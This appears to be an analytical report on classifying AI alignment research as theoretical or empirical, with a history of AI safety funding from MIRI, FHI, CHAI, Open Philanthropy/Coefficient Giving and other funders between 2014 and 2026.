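The debate proofs also guarantee less about real systems than the word "proof" may suggest. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that some of the proofs describe an equilibrium, in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy. Those proofs apply only if training gets close enough to the equilibrium. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate also allows dishonesty in a small fraction of cases, ε. If ε were one in a thousand, a system could give 1,000 dishonest answers in a million without breaking the guarantee. Experiments with trained debaters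 are empirical.

Guaranteed-safe AI is harder to classify with the two questions. An AI system produces an output, such as a program for controlling machinery, and a proof that the output meets a safety requirement within a mathematical model of the world. The proof is about the output, not about an idealized agent or the network that produced it. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), suggests balancing electricity grids as an early use. The requirement might be that no power line carries more than its limit, and the model would describe how demand varies and how current flows.

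Such a proof would hold whatever the AI's motives were, but it would be of little use if the model left out something important, such as storms that bring down lines. The middle count is the first to include this work, as a formal guarantee. Arb Research's list for this work also includes a benchmark of how well AI writes formally verified programs, which is an experiment on trained networks.

### Singular learning theory and computational mechanics

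Singular learning theory, which Timaeus applies to AI, starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters can work equally well. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, describes how fast the volume of nearly-best settings shrinks as the permitted error falls. In simple cases, the volume of settings whose error is within ε of the best is proportional to ε^λ.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, whose best value is 0. If the error is w², the values of w that keep the error within ε of its minimum run from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, they run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the range by a factor of ten when the error is w², but only by a factor of about three when it is w⁴. When λ is low, the parameters can be set less precisely, and the model counts as simpler in the theory.

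Researchers can estimate a version of λ for a real network at different points in its training. The AI Security Institute's agenda includes the question of whether these estimates could be used to predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty. The MATS page *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* advertises research placements with two of Timaeus's leaders. Some of the projects are theoretical, such as proving that a sampling method converges, and others are empirical, such as improving methods for making a model forget something. Most projects involve both theoretical and empirical work. The broad count is the first to include these projects.

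*Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024) describes Simplex's subject as a branch of physics that studies how to predict random processes. For example, a source might endlessly repeat a 0, a 1 and then a random digit (0 or 1), while a reader starts at an unknown point. If the reader sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random one, so the reader should expect a random digit next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next digit is also a 1, it must be the random digit, and a 0 is certain to follow. Each of these states of belief is a set of probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point.

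In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) calculated the points for a more complicated source, where the points form a fractal. They trained a small network to predict the source's output, then searched the network's 64-dimensional internal activity and found a two-dimensional slice that closely matched the fractal. When they shuffled which beliefs went with which inputs, the pattern disappeared.

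In a later Simplex study, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues combined a theorem and an experiment more closely. They used a source with five hidden parts, each with three possible states. Tracking every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each part separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. They proved that separate tracking loses no information if the parts are independent of each other once the output is known. A network might still have tracked every combination, so they trained one to find out. About ten dimensions captured 95% of the variation in its activity, whereas a network tracking every combination would have needed 135 to capture the same share.

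*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) presents a mathematical theory of trained networks that an experiment could have refuted, so it belongs in the broad count. It is harder to sort the people who do such work into theorists and experimenters. Mateusz Piotrowski, for example, ran most of the paper's experiments and also helped develop the mathematics.

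### How existing surveys sort the same work

| Work | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Arb Research | First count to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | No separate category | Theory | Narrow |
| Theorems about assistance games | RL safety (all of CHAI) | Goal robustness | Narrow |
| Proofs about debate | No separate category | Several places, including theory | Middle |
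| Guaranteed-safe AI | Provably safe AI (ARIA) | Safety by construction | Middle |
| Singular learning theory | Interpretability (Timaeus) | Interpretability | Broad |
| Computational mechanics | Interpretability (Simplex) | Interpretability | Broad |

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives each organization a single category, which hides theorists at larger organizations. All 50 FTE at the AI Security Institute appear under evaluations, although its alignment team works on proofs about debate. Google DeepMind's 30 FTE appear under miscellaneous technical research.

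Arb Research sorts research programmes instead, and has a separate branch for theory. But the same work can appear more than once, so adding up the lists would overcount it. One document, a sketch of how debate could support a case that a system is safe, appears in three places, only one of them under theory. The staffing estimates are also very wide, at 1 to 10 full-time equivalents for natural abstractions and 10 to 100 for guaranteed-safe AI.

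Comparing the theory branch from year to year would also be risky. Shallow Review's *Methodology*, which explains Arb Research's survey, says the categories are specific to 2025. The main division was between "control" and "understanding" in 2024, and between "black-box" and "white-box" in 2025. The survey also grew from about 300 links to about 800, partly because the team searched harder.

Sources differ on whether singular learning theory and computational mechanics count as theory. MATS, the training programme, put Simplex in its theory track for autumn 2026, alongside agent foundations and the Alignment Research Center. But MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai* labels both of Simplex's founders as interpretability researchers. The theory track also includes projects on whether AI systems have moral status, which is not alignment research. The AI Security Institute puts singular learning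 theory under learning theory, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, covers the closely related study of how networks develop during training.

Research that applies singular learning theory to neural networks can reasonably be called either interpretability or theory, since the first label refers to what researchers hope to understand and the second to how they go about it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) traces this research to the interpretability community, but describes its aim as predicting from first principles how networks learn.

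A project's academic field does not determine whether it is theoretical or empirical. UK AISI describes the Alignment Project's first 60 grants as spanning fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. An economist might prove a theorem about incentives or run an experiment on language models, so classifying a grant requires reading its project description.

### General-support grants and changes of direction

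Many grants have no project description. The funder Coefficient Giving writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that its early AI grants went mainly to training programmes and new research centres, which had a lot of freedom to try different approaches. A general-support grant pays for whatever the recipient decides to do, which can change before the money runs out.

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million over two years for general support of the Alignment Research Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. The center worked on worst-case theory and also had a team that tested language models for dangerous abilities. That team became a separate organization, METR, in 2023. Counting all or none of the grant as theory would probably be wrong. Without a breakdown of the center's spending, the best available figure for theory in the middle count is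 a range from nothing to $1.25 million.

A single large grant can make that range very wide. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from Timaeus and the AI Security Institute launched in 2026, plans to pursue both theory and experiments. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant will fund both, along with a small budget for grants to others. About $52 million of the $160 million depends on hiring and computing needs, and nobody can yet say how much will go to theory.

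Organizations also change direction, so labels should apply to one year at a time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists OpenAI under language-model safety from 2016, three years before GPT-2. It assigns MIRI's technical staff to agent foundations until 2024, even though most of MIRI's research from 2017 to 2020 was on its engineering-heavy projects. Timaeus may be changing too. It began with the aim of making fundamental breakthroughs through mathematics and science, but for 2025 it planned to concentrate on techniques that could make current and near-future models safer.

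MIRI's projects from 2017 to 2020 are especially hard to classify, because outsiders can't tell how much of the unpublished work consisted of proofs about idealized agents. Any count that covers those years should include one total with MIRI's private research and one without it.

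## Research capacity in 2017

In 2014 almost all work on AI safety took place at two organizations, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which spent $1.75 million between them. By 2016 more than 50 organizations had AI safety programmes, and they spent about $6.6 million. These estimates come from a February 2017 survey by Sebastian Farquhar of FHI, which AI Impacts published as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. He added up the budgets of organizations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machines more intelligent than people.

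| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| All technical research | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics and outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 (assumed) |
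| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 |

Only the technical rows correspond to alignment research. The 2017 forecast is the least reliable column. Farquhar called it a very loose guess, and its rows add up to about $10.1 million, not $10.5 million. It also leaves out a second round of grants from the Future of Life Institute. The figures for earlier years have gaps too, because he excluded mainstream computer scientists who had other reasons for working on related subjects such as verification. He tried to count money in the year organizations spent it, not the year funders announced it, so his totals are hard to compare with lists of grants.

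MIRI is the largest entry, and its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, show that it spent $0.95 million in 2014, $1.65 million in 2015, $1.76 million in 2016 and $2.12 million in 2017, all close to Farquhar's numbers. By these figures, MIRI accounted for 54% of the field's total spending in 2014, 50% in 2015 and 27% in 2016. Its share halved while its spending nearly doubled, because other organizations had entered the field. This change in the field's makeup was well under way before Christiano published his argument for prosaic alignment in November 2016, and years before outsiders could use GPT-3.

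### How many researchers there were

MIRI had the largest research group. In September 2016 it counted seven technical staff: six research fellows and one assistant fellow (MIRI 2016). This count excluded Soares, whose job was mainly administrative. MIRI had started 2015 with a research team of three.

Farquhar thought Google DeepMind probably came second, with three to four FTE at the end of 2016. He put OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google AI group, at 0.5 to 1.5 FTE each, and his budget entries imply 1.5 at OpenAI and 0.5 at Google Brain. That gives MIRI and these three groups 12 to 13 FTE in total, with 54% to 58% at MIRI. He based the numbers for the three groups on conversations, and one unreported hire could change MIRI's share by several percentage points.

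MIRI's share of researchers in these groups was thus about twice its share of all spending. This is partly because total spending includes strategy, outreach and university research, and MIRI accounted for 38% of the technical part. The difference also comes partly from how Farquhar estimated companies' costs. No company published its safety spending, so he multiplied his estimate of the number of researchers at each company by $300,000 a year, a rough figure for salary, overheads and computing.

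In 2016, MIRI's total spending was about $252,000 for each of its seven researchers. But MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year assigns only $1.15 million to its research programme, or about $164,000 per researcher. If company researchers had also cost $164,000 each, the companies would have spent about $0.9 million instead of $1.6 million, and MIRI's share of technical spending would have been 44%.

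The assumption has a bigger effect on growth. Company spending rose by $0.9 million between 2015 and 2016, equivalent to three people at $300,000 each, and this was more than a quarter of the field's growth that year. Most of DeepMind's new researchers arrived at the very end of 2016, so the $1 million that Farquhar entered for DeepMind seems to include a full year's cost for people who had barely started.

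Farquhar wrote that several important researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute. He warned that such a move could multiply a person's cost roughly tenfold. Someone who left a $30,000 position for a company would add $270,000 to the field's spending, even if they did the same research.

Jan Leike was one of the researchers who switched from theory to experiments, starting with a move to industry several years before the models he later worked on existed. According to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*, the institute hired him that year, and he then went to DeepMind while remaining an FHI associate. He was a theorist at the time. With Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI, he solved the grain of truth problem, a long-standing question in game theory about how players who are unsure of each other's strategies can all start with beliefs that leave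 room for what the others will actually do. His later work at OpenAI was empirical.

### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

Not all of MIRI's seven researchers worked on agent foundations. In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, for the case in which general AI resembles present-day machine learning (MIRI 2016). Half of its team at the time (Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) planned to spend most of their time on it for at least the next year.

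One of the agenda's eight problems concerned ambiguous training data. Suppose a program learns to recognize tanks from photographs in which the sky is cloudy whenever there is a tank and sunny whenever there isn't. The photographs don't show whether it should look for tanks or for clouds. When it meets a tank in sunshine, it ought to notice the ambiguity and ask a person. Before anyone used such a system, the researchers wanted to establish limits on how often it would make mistakes and how often it would have to ask. Another problem was how to train a system to report on its own work so that a person could judge that work, for example by disclosing that a story it wrote was plagiarized.

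These questions were about machine learning, but MIRI expected to answer them mostly with theory. Several of them, such as how to design an agent with no incentive to prevent its own shutdown, concern idealized agents and belong in the narrow count. Questions about limits on a learning program's error rate fit better in the middle count. Some of the work was programming. Ryan Carey, the assistant fellow, joined in September to support Taylor and also set up machine-learning software for a project with LaVictoire.

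The announcement cited recent progress in deep learning as a reason for the new agenda, and thanked Christiano and Yudkowsky for many of the initial ideas. That October, in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, an online question-and-answer session, Soares emphasized hiring instead. He saw the new agenda as a natural result of new people joining, not as a change of strategy. He, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had written the agent foundations agenda when they were MIRI's only full-time researchers. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch then joined and wrote the new one, which reflected their own views.

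MIRI made little progress on its new agenda. Its *2016 in review* (2017) describes sizable progress on logical uncertainty, but less than expected on error tolerance and value specification, the agenda's two focus areas. The team spent much of the second half of 2016 writing up results and proposals. Open Philanthropy did not review the agenda thoroughly when it assessed MIRI for a grant in 2016, because MIRI had done very little work on it by then.

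In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published that April, Soares predicted only limited progress in both areas over the coming year. Yet MIRI's senior staff had become more convinced of the agenda's premise. They now thought general AI was more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had believed a year or two earlier. They therefore also thought it was more likely to resemble existing systems. One reason was the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which had beaten the best professionals without any great conceptual advance. MIRI was also recruiting software engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning.

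MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Taylor and LaVictoire had left and that four full-time researchers had joined, including Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*. MIRI had seven fellows and assistant fellows in March, so if nobody else came or went, it now had nine. Its research staff was therefore still growing in mid-2017, as it began to put more effort into the private projects that are hard to classify.

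In September 2016, MIRI expected to split its time about equally between the two agendas. An equal split would give agent foundations about 3.5 FTE, or 27% to 29% of the researchers at MIRI and the three companies. Counting all seven MIRI researchers as agent foundations specialists would double that starting share and make any later decline look steeper.

### The Future of Humanity Institute and CHAI

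FHI was larger than MIRI's research team but did much less technical work. By its own count, it grew by a third in 2016, to around 24 people, including support staff and associates whose main jobs might be elsewhere. It studied humanity's long-term prospects, AI strategy, technical AI safety and biotechnology, and planned to focus even more on AI strategy in 2017.

The institute's report on the second quarter of 2017 lists eight people, one of them an intern, under long-term and AI strategy (FHI, 2017). Under AI safety it lists three of the institute's own researchers (Stuart Armstrong, Eric Drexler and Owain Evans), three interns, and Leike, who was already at DeepMind. None of the three researchers worked only on alignment. Armstrong also published a paper on why advanced civilizations might be dormant, and Evans helped survey AI researchers about when machines would match people.

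Their technical work was partly theoretical and partly empirical. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied how people could repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without the agent learning from the interruptions. Evans's team tried to prevent disasters during training by having people step in when an agent playing Atari games was about to make a catastrophic move. A second program then learned to take over from them. The team concluded that its method would not scale to harder settings.

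Open Philanthropy (2017) thought FHI's technical skill in machine learning was "somewhat limited", though it was pleased that some recent recruits had a background in it. FHI was spending about £1 million a year and expected to spend £1.3 million in 2017. Farquhar counted FHI's entire budget as strategy, so his technical total leaves out Armstrong, Drexler and Evans. Adding all three to the researchers at MIRI and the companies would reduce MIRI's share to 44–47%.

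The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley, had barely started. Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, according to CHAI's news page *Anca Dragan Publishes “Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives”*. That averages $1.1 million a year, but Farquhar estimated that CHAI spent only $50,000 in 2016 and would spend $500,000 in 2017. Counting the whole grant in 2016 would make CHAI look about three times as large as MIRI.

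By 2020 the center had 9 faculty investigators and 18 affiliated faculty, with branches at Michigan and Cornell (CHAI 2020), but these figures don't show how large it was in 2017. Professors also divide their time among many projects, and their universities pay most of their salaries, so neither a list of names nor a grant total measures how much alignment research they did.

Recruitment could be harder than raising money. Before CHAI opened, MIRI and Russell won $75,000 to hire a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley who would study how to build AI that accepts correction. They couldn't fill the post in time and cancelled the project. Farquhar expected slow hiring to limit spending at the new academic centers.

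### Varied work at universities

Most of the university money in 2016 came from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition. Farquhar's breakdown includes 20 technical projects that the competition funded at universities and independent research institutes. Together they spent about $1.2 million in 2016, or less than $60,000 each on average. He had no accounts from the individual projects, so he assumed that each spent nothing in 2015, 37% of its grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

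The projects had little in common. Researchers at Georgia Tech studied how to tell when a deep network was going to be wrong. A group at Oregon State University worked on detecting and explaining anomalies, and one at Padua worked on ethical principles for collective decisions. Projects at Oxford and Washington examined how a machine might learn or apply human values. Several of these subjects were already part of ordinary computer science, and researchers could work on them without sharing MIRI's view of idealized agents.

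The grants also supported some formal work, including three projects at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Cambridge on mathematically verifying AI systems or their reasoning. Together these spent about $120,000 in 2016. About half of MIRI's budget paid for agent foundations, and that half was 19% of all technical spending that year. MIRI's whole budget was 38%, or 40% with the three verification projects. The true share of theoretical work could be somewhat higher, since project titles don't show how much of the work was proof, and the technical total excludes Armstrong's theoretical research at FHI.

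Early in 2017 an observer could therefore conclude that the field needed more empirical work. Farquhar called MIRI's agenda the largest coherent research project in the field. For the sake of diversity, he wanted more established AI researchers to lead work on other agendas. His example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Chris Olah of Google Brain, Dario Amodei of OpenAI and others. It set out safety problems that machine-learning researchers could study. A funder who took that advice would have moved money towards machine learning without needing to believe that theory had failed or that alignment was easy.

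## Grants since 2017

In March 2017, a month after Farquhar published his survey, Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million, to be paid over three years. Each year's $10 million was nearly as much as Farquhar had forecast the whole field would spend in 2017. Open Philanthropy (2017) noted that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI itself, and expected the main benefit to come from a partnership that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. The grant looks like the start of a shift from theory to machine learning, but outsiders cannot say how much of it paid for alignment research. What the grant records seem to show about the next three years depends on that amount.

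### Awards to MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI and Redwood Research

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI grew over the same period. It had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. In October 2017 it awarded $3.75 million over three years, aiming to pay about half of MIRI's budget. It awarded another $2.65 million over two years in February 2019. It made its last and largest award, $7.70 million over two years, in February 2020.

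CHAI, which does both theoretical and experimental work, received $5.56 million over five years when it launched in 2016. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11.96 million over another five years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit known mainly for experiments on language models, was new in 2021, when Open Philanthropy gave it four grants totaling $9.42 million. Open Philanthropy gave it another $10.7 million over 18 months in August 2022, and $5.3 million more in 2023.

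| Year of award | MIRI ($ million) | CHAI | OpenAI | Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.50 | 5.56 | | |
| 2017 | 3.75 | | 30.00 | |
| 2019 | 2.65 | | | |
| 2020 | 7.70 | | | |
| 2021 | | 11.96 | | 9.42 |
| 2022 | | | | 10.70 |
| 2023 | | | | 5.30 |
| Total | 14.61 | 17.51 | 30.00 | 25.42 |

MIRI's awards end in 2020 and Redwood's begin in 2021, but this timing is weaker evidence than it seems that the funder replaced theory with experiments. Redwood was a new organization, so it couldn't have received anything much earlier. MIRI still had money from the 2020 award when it scaled back its research in 2021, and it hadn't needed a formal fundraiser since 2019, so it may not have needed another grant.

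The MIRI column also overstates Open Philanthropy's funding for agent foundations, because MIRI's main projects from 2017 to 2020 were engineering-heavy. Grants to MIRI rose until 2020, but the portion that funded theory may not have.

### Spreading multi-year grants over their terms

A table of awards by date makes funding look more abrupt than it was. It shows nothing for MIRI in 2018 or 2021, though earlier grants were still supporting it in both years. The next table divides each grant equally over its term, starting in the year of the award. For example, one third of Redwood's 18-month grant is counted in 2022 and two thirds in 2023. Grants without a stated term are counted in full in their first year.

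| Year | MIRI ($ million) | CHAI | OpenAI | Redwood | MIRI's share | MIRI's share without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 2017 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 10.00 | 0 | 10% | 53% |
| 2018 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 10.00 | 0 | 10% | 53% |
| 2019 | 2.58 | 1.11 | 10.00 | 0 | 19% | 70% |
| 2020 | 5.18 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 | 82% | 82% |
| 2021 | 3.85 | 2.39 | 0 | 9.42 | 25% | 25% |
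| 2022 | 0 | 2.39 | 0 | 3.57 | 0% | 0% |
| 2023 | 0 | 2.39 | 0 | 12.43 | 0% | 0% |

Between 2016 and 2017, MIRI's funding more than doubled, but its share of the four groups' funding fell from 31% to 10%, entirely because of the OpenAI grant. By 2020 its share was higher than it had been in 2016. If OpenAI is excluded, MIRI's share never fell before 2021. Grants to these four groups are therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was turning away from theory in the late 2010s, unless the OpenAI grant counts as funding for empirical alignment research.

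The percentages are rough because they leave out Open Philanthropy's other grantees. For example, Open Philanthropy lists $1.5 million for alignment research at Stanford in 2021, which would lower MIRI's share that year from 25% to 22%. Counting earlier grants to other universities could also lower MIRI's share before 2020.

Open Philanthropy may still have funded theory in 2022 and 2023, despite the zeros for those years. If all of CHAI's work counted as theory, theory's share would be 40% in 2022 and 16% in 2023. Those shares would be too high, since Open Philanthropy also paid $1.13 million for a computing cluster for CHAI, which isn't needed to prove theorems. The Alignment Research Center may also have spent part of two 2022 grants on worst-case theory. The $1.25 million grant in November followed an earlier award in March, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General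 Support (November 2022)*.

Spreading the money differently gives slightly different figures. MIRI (2020) combined the new award with about $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant and expected $4.38 million a year for two years, roughly 60% of its planned budget. The table's figures for 2020 and 2021 average $4.5 million. MIRI also had other donors. Along with the new award, it announced $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university research groups, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Putting the entire $7.70 million in 2020 would therefore be a much bigger error, because it would match MIRI's total spending that year and make Open Philanthropy seem to have paid for everything.

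### The fall in technical grants after 2022

In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, Thomas Barnes (2024) sorted Open Philanthropy's technical grants by subject. He downloaded the funder's list of grants in October 2024, kept those in its category for risks from advanced AI, and removed the policy grants. He gave each remaining grant a subject, such as interpretability or evaluations, and grouped the subjects into five clusters: empirical work, theory, forecasting and evaluating, fieldbuilding, and other. He spent a few hours on the analysis, usually classified grants by name alone, and warned that there were definitely errors.

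Barnes found $28 million in technical grants for 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks made up 68% of it, mostly because of a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Other technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and he projected $10.8 million for 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. He seems to have assumed that awards would continue at the same rate for the last two months of the year, since the other 32% of the $28 million is about $9 million, and 9 × 12/10 = 10.8.

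Barnes gives no dollar figure for the theory cluster in his written findings. The cluster excludes evaluations, so it can have received at most about $9 million by October 2024. It probably received much less, because that sum also covered interpretability, robustness and fieldbuilding. Barnes grouped evaluations with forecasting, although testing a language model is an experiment. Comparing only the "empirical" and "theory" clusters would therefore leave out most of the year's experimental work.

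He also had to sort awards named only "General Support", such as those to MIRI and Redwood.

The timing of multi-year grants explains part of the fall. If the 2022 total includes all $10.7 million of Redwood's 18-month grant, moving two thirds of it to 2023 gives $55.0 million for 2022 and $50.6 million for 2023. The drop then shrinks from 30% to 8%. Spreading the other grants could shift the totals further in either direction.

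The drop in 2024 is harder to dismiss. Coefficient Giving later put its technical grants for that year at $46 million, well above the $34 million that Barnes's figures imply for the full year. But Barnes had already found $19 million in grants for evaluations, which leaves at most $27 million for everything else. That is still less than half of the 2022 figure, provided that he and the funder defined technical safety in roughly the same way.

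So funding for technical work other than evaluations fell in those two years, and much of that work was experimental. Barnes wasn't mainly worried about theory. He divided the grants into direct work on making AI safer, including theory and interpretability, and investments meant to help later, such as training and evaluations. Most of the money went to investments. He feared that evaluations would help people understand very well how and when dangerous systems appear without stopping anyone from building them.

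### The FTX Future Fund and smaller funders

The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, operated only in 2022, Open Philanthropy's peak year. It opened in February and closed in November, when the exchange went bankrupt. Between February and August it gave about $32 million to AI safety, half of Barnes's total for Open Philanthropy's technical grants that year, excluding evaluations. Many recipients of later grants had to return them. The collapse made money scarcer just before Open Philanthropy's technical grants fell. It affected grantees of every kind, and no published breakdown shows whether theorists lost more than experimenters.

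The Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI grants varied widely from year to year, falling from about $30 million in 2023 to $13 million in 2024. These totals include grants for policy and public outreach, so changes in them may not reflect changes in funding for alignment research.

The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller, granting roughly $4 million a year for AI safety in 2023 and 2024, but it matters more for theory than its size suggests. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. Redwood's 2022 award would have paid for more than 400 grants of that size. A theorist working alone can work on a small grant, so theorists could make up a larger share of the people funded by philanthropic grants than of the money.

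### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's technical grants recovered after it issued a new call for proposals in early 2025. Longterm Wiki records a planned budget of roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, with more available if the proposals were good enough. Coefficient Giving says the call helped to more than triple its technical grants in a year. It also says that it had come to see empirical safety work as more tractable because AI had become more capable, and that the main limits were now money and skilled people, where before it had been short of promising research directions.

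Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, gives much larger totals because it also counts security and fieldbuilding.

| What the total covers | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical grants that Barnes found by October | 28 | | |
| All technical AI safety grants | 46 | 157 | |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 (expected) |

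Comparing figures from different rows can greatly distort the growth rate. Going from Barnes's $28 million to the $351 million for 2025 would be a twelvefold increase, but technical grants grew by a factor of 3.4 and the wider category doubled. If Coefficient defined technical safety the same way in both totals, technical grants rose from 27% to 45% of the wider category.

Grants have been much larger in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, announced in July, exceeds all its technical grants in 2025 combined and is about eleven times the $14.6 million of general support that MIRI received between 2016 and 2020. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Pirate Wires (*Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026) that it was Coefficient's biggest technical safety grant so far. If Coefficient's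 commitments reach $1 billion, the grant will be 16% of them, so theory's share could vary by up to 16 percentage points depending on how one divides the grant between theory and experiments.

Redwood has grown too. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million for it over two years, or about $35 million a year, roughly four times its average from 2021 to 2023. The headline of Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, mentions a $36 million grant instead, which may cover only part of the same support. Both amounts include future spending, so, as in 2017, a total based on commitments will overstate how much research the money paid for in the year they were announced.

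Other funders also expect to give more. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of funders and their budgets, estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million. The bulletin's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is $250 million, up from nothing in 2025. Its 2026 estimates, including those for Coefficient and the smaller funders, total about $1.8 billion, up from around $550 million in 2025.

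These are rough guesses. The Longview estimate doubles the figure for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so a large share of its money may not go to alignment research. Stan connects a possible $40 billion a year in new giving to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Coefficient Giving also expects more philanthropic money but doesn't know how much will come or when.

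None of the totals for 2025 or 2026 separates theory from experiments. Separating them for 2025 would require reading the descriptions of more than 200 technical grants and deciding how to count the general-support ones. The $40 million call had a published list of research areas, but its original budget was only about a quarter of what Coefficient eventually gave.

### Gaps and errors in grant databases

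A funder's public list of grants can be far from complete. Coefficient says it made more than 200 technical grants in 2025, but the bulletin reports only 184 grants of any kind, including policy, in the public list for Coefficient's AI fund that year. Coefficient may have listed some of the others under different headings or not published them. The bulletin reports just 46 grants for 2026, although Coefficient was giving faster than ever that year. Counts based on the public list will therefore tend to understate grantmaking in recent years, and Barnes's 2024 figures may be too low for the same reason.

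Searching by grant category can also miss alignment funding. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy gave about $1.04 million to ARENA, a programme that trains machine-learning engineers for alignment jobs. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* shows that the funder classified the grant as capacity building for global catastrophic risks, so a search of only the AI category, like Barnes's, would leave it out. Such omissions make the empirical side of the field look smaller, because ARENA mostly teaches skills for running experiments.

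Funders also change grant amounts later while leaving the grants listed under their original year. A 2024 copy of Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* lists $500,000 for interns at CHAI. Longterm Wiki lists $1.05 million for the same grant, after an update in May 2025. Two people who download the list at different times can therefore get different totals for the same past year. The figures above for MIRI's 2019 award and CHAI's 2021 renewal also include later changes.

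Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists MIRI's largest grant as $6.24 million, while Open Philanthropy, a related funder, lists it as $7.70 million. The $1.46 million difference is the share that Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, was supposed to provide through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. The partnership fell through, but other donors covered his share, so MIRI still received the full amount. Using Good Ventures' figure would lower MIRI's total from 2016 to 2020 by 10%. The two funders' records also differ for Redwood in 2021, where Good Ventures lists two grants worth $8.79 million in total and Open Philanthropy lists four worth $9.42 million.

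The organization that receives a grant isn't always the one that spends it. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* records $50,000 that went through MIRI to AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions about AI. A search for grants to Berkeley would miss at least $2.9 million in staff, interns and computing that CHAI received through BERI. MIRI also received a separate $150,000 for stipends and guidance to help programmers and other technical people move into work on AI risk, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. That grant doesn't belong in a total for MIRI's research.

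Adding funders' totals together can count a substantial share of grants twice. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund about $3.1 million in 2023, and the fund made $6.7 million in grants that year, so nearly half of the fund's grants could be double counted. Adding recipients' announcements to funders' totals carries the same risk. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. That money could all be in the funders' own totals already.

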